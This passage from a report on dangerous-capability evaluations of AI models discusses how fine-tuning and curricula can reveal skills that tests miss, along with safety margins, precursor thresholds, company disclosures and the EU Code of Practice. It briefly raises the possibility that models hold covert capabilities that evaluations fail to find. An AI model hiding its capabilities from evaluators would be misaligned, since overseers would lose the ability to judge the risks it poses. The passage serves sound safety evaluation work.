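If $q$ is 30% and the method finds half of all learnable skills, a failure lowers the chance only to about 18%. If the method finds 95% of them, the chance falls to about 2%. A low score can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on the method that produced it.

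Estimating $s$ takes many controls. Even if a team succeeds on 20 out of 20, it can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that its method misses almost 14% of learnable skills. The controls also have to resemble the dangerous task. Success at teaching a model school mathematics would be weak evidence that the method could teach it to carry out a long network attack on which it starts at zero.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should state the assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For training, they would report the recipes they tried, the budget and the results of the controls alongside the score. They would write "No recipe we tried within €1 million scored above 20% on new tasks" rather than "The model cannot do this", so that others have the information they need to test the claim.

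### Safety margins and retesting

An evaluator can also allow for undiscovered improvements by placing the limit for release below the real danger line. In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) tried to estimate how large this safety margin should be. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required a model to act as an agent, such as fixing a server or building a simple website:

| Version of GPT-4 | Success rate |
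|---|---|
| Base model | 5% |
| After OpenAI's further training | 30% |
| With METR's best tools, prompts and selection of actions | 38% |

OpenAI's training made about as much difference as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own additions raised the score by 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to find once a developer has trained a model competently as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

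These figures are a poor guide to the effect of curricula. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service, and it did not train the model on demonstrations of the tasks. An 8-point margin would have been far too small for Ran-Milo and colleagues' equation problems, where adding easier problems raised accuracy by 43 points. On the factory puzzles, the margin would have had to be 100 points. A fixed margin suits tasks on which the model already has some success and improves gradually, but it makes little sense when the score can stay at zero and then jump.

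For those tasks, the evaluator can set the threshold at an easier version. *Declare and Justify* describes testing for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous one, and stopping development or deployment when a model shows them. This assumes that enough time and compute separate the precursor from the full capability. A good curriculum may shrink that gap, since a model that has mastered every easier version may need little more training to reach the target. A cautious evaluator would therefore choose a precursor several levels below the target.

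Clymer suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation as training methods and tools improve. If the weights are secure, the developer can respond to a worrying result by adding safeguards or withdrawing access. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither, so the margin at release must also cover later advances.

### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

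In 2025, few developers claimed to train models on dangerous tasks before testing them. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reviewed the companies' public reports in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). He found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions with task-specific training, and he found limited evidence that it had done so. The gpt-oss study later that year was a clear example of such testing. A commenter who had worked on early plans for dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled that everyone had expected the tests to include fine-tuning eventually.

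The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a fuller picture of the methods that eight companies reported for their main models that November:

| Company | Reported methods |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tools, scaffolding, revised prompts, more computing per question, and models without refusal training |
| OpenAI | Tools, scaffolding, prompts, up to 12 attempts, and custom training such as removing refusals |
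| Google DeepMind | Tools, scaffolding, varied prompts, and up to 50 attempts |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

OpenAI's entry leaves open whether the custom training went beyond removing refusals to teaching new skills.

Some companies now rely less on showing that their models lack dangerous capabilities. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI accept that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists to make biological weapons, and rely on safeguards and security to prevent it. A missed skill weakens that argument less, because the company already assumes that the model is dangerous. Anthropic also changed its safety policy in February 2026 to put less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*,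 a summary of one of its system cards.

Companies still claim that their models lack the capabilities for more serious threats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with novel ones. One reason is that the model has weaknesses, shared with an earlier model, that limit its ability to replace scarce experts. The card's summary of these tests mentions no training to remove these weaknesses. If a small amount of targeted training could remove them, the judgement would hold only while nobody outside the company could train the model.

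Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case about what the company's models might do by themselves on a different claim, that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists the chance that they do as a limitation. This is closer to Clymer's second purpose, for which finding hidden skills matters more than teaching new ones.

OpenAI has tested at least one specialized model, the life sciences version described in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and virology troubleshooting. This is an improvement, since Adler had complained that companies sometimes had specialized internal versions and did not seem to test them. But a model specialized for legitimate research may still fall short of one that an attacker has trained for a particular weapon.

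Outside evaluators often have little time to try different recipes, including different curricula, even where a developer allows training. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview (METR, 2026). METR ran only a small number of its own tests to assess how well the model could do AI research. Its first view of Mythos 5.2 also relied on this kind of access and on company information, though a later assessment drew on much more internal information (METR, 2026). SecureBio received its first version of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13.

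Safety margins are also hard to apply when a policy doesn't define the danger line in numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

### Official guidance and the EU Code

Advice from evaluators emphasizes prompts and tools more than training. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* describes a level of elicitation meant to balance safety against cost, which an experienced small team could hopefully achieve within a month. A month is realistic for an evaluator, but a determined group with an open-weight model could continue for much longer.

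The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, tools, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize one another as elicitation techniques. It reports research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. None of these techniques changes the model's weights, but the protocol's experimental advice would also suit a comparison of training recipes. It advises researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of training, and report failures as well as successes. Reporting failures also shows how many recipes were tried, which readers need to know to judge the best score. The institute also recommends considering what different attackers know and how much computing they can afford.

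The EU *Code of Practice* goes further by naming fine-tuning, alongside prompting, tools and scaffolding, as an example of how to elicit a model's capabilities. Companies that sign it commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimizes the risk of underestimating a model. At a minimum, their elicitation has to match what relevant misuse actors could do. The Code does not mention curricula or require fine-tuning in every case. But if attackers can download a model's weights and train it, prompting alone would probably not meet that minimum.

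The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations, twice the time METR had for Mythos 5.1. Under its provisions, evaluation teams should have enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs that lower scores. Where appropriate, they should also have access to gradients and to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Independent evaluators should get adequate access, time and resources under the same provisions.

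The Code lets a model skip independent external evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed. To qualify, it must score no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor differences. But two models with equal scores can differ in what further training would teach them, so this exemption could let a learnable skill go undetected. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that no new risk scenario is foreseeable and that no known difference between the models could materially increase the risk, but a difference in how easily they learn may not be known until someone trains them both.

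The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, so companies can show compliance in another way. The Act's obligations are binding and took effect for new models in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).
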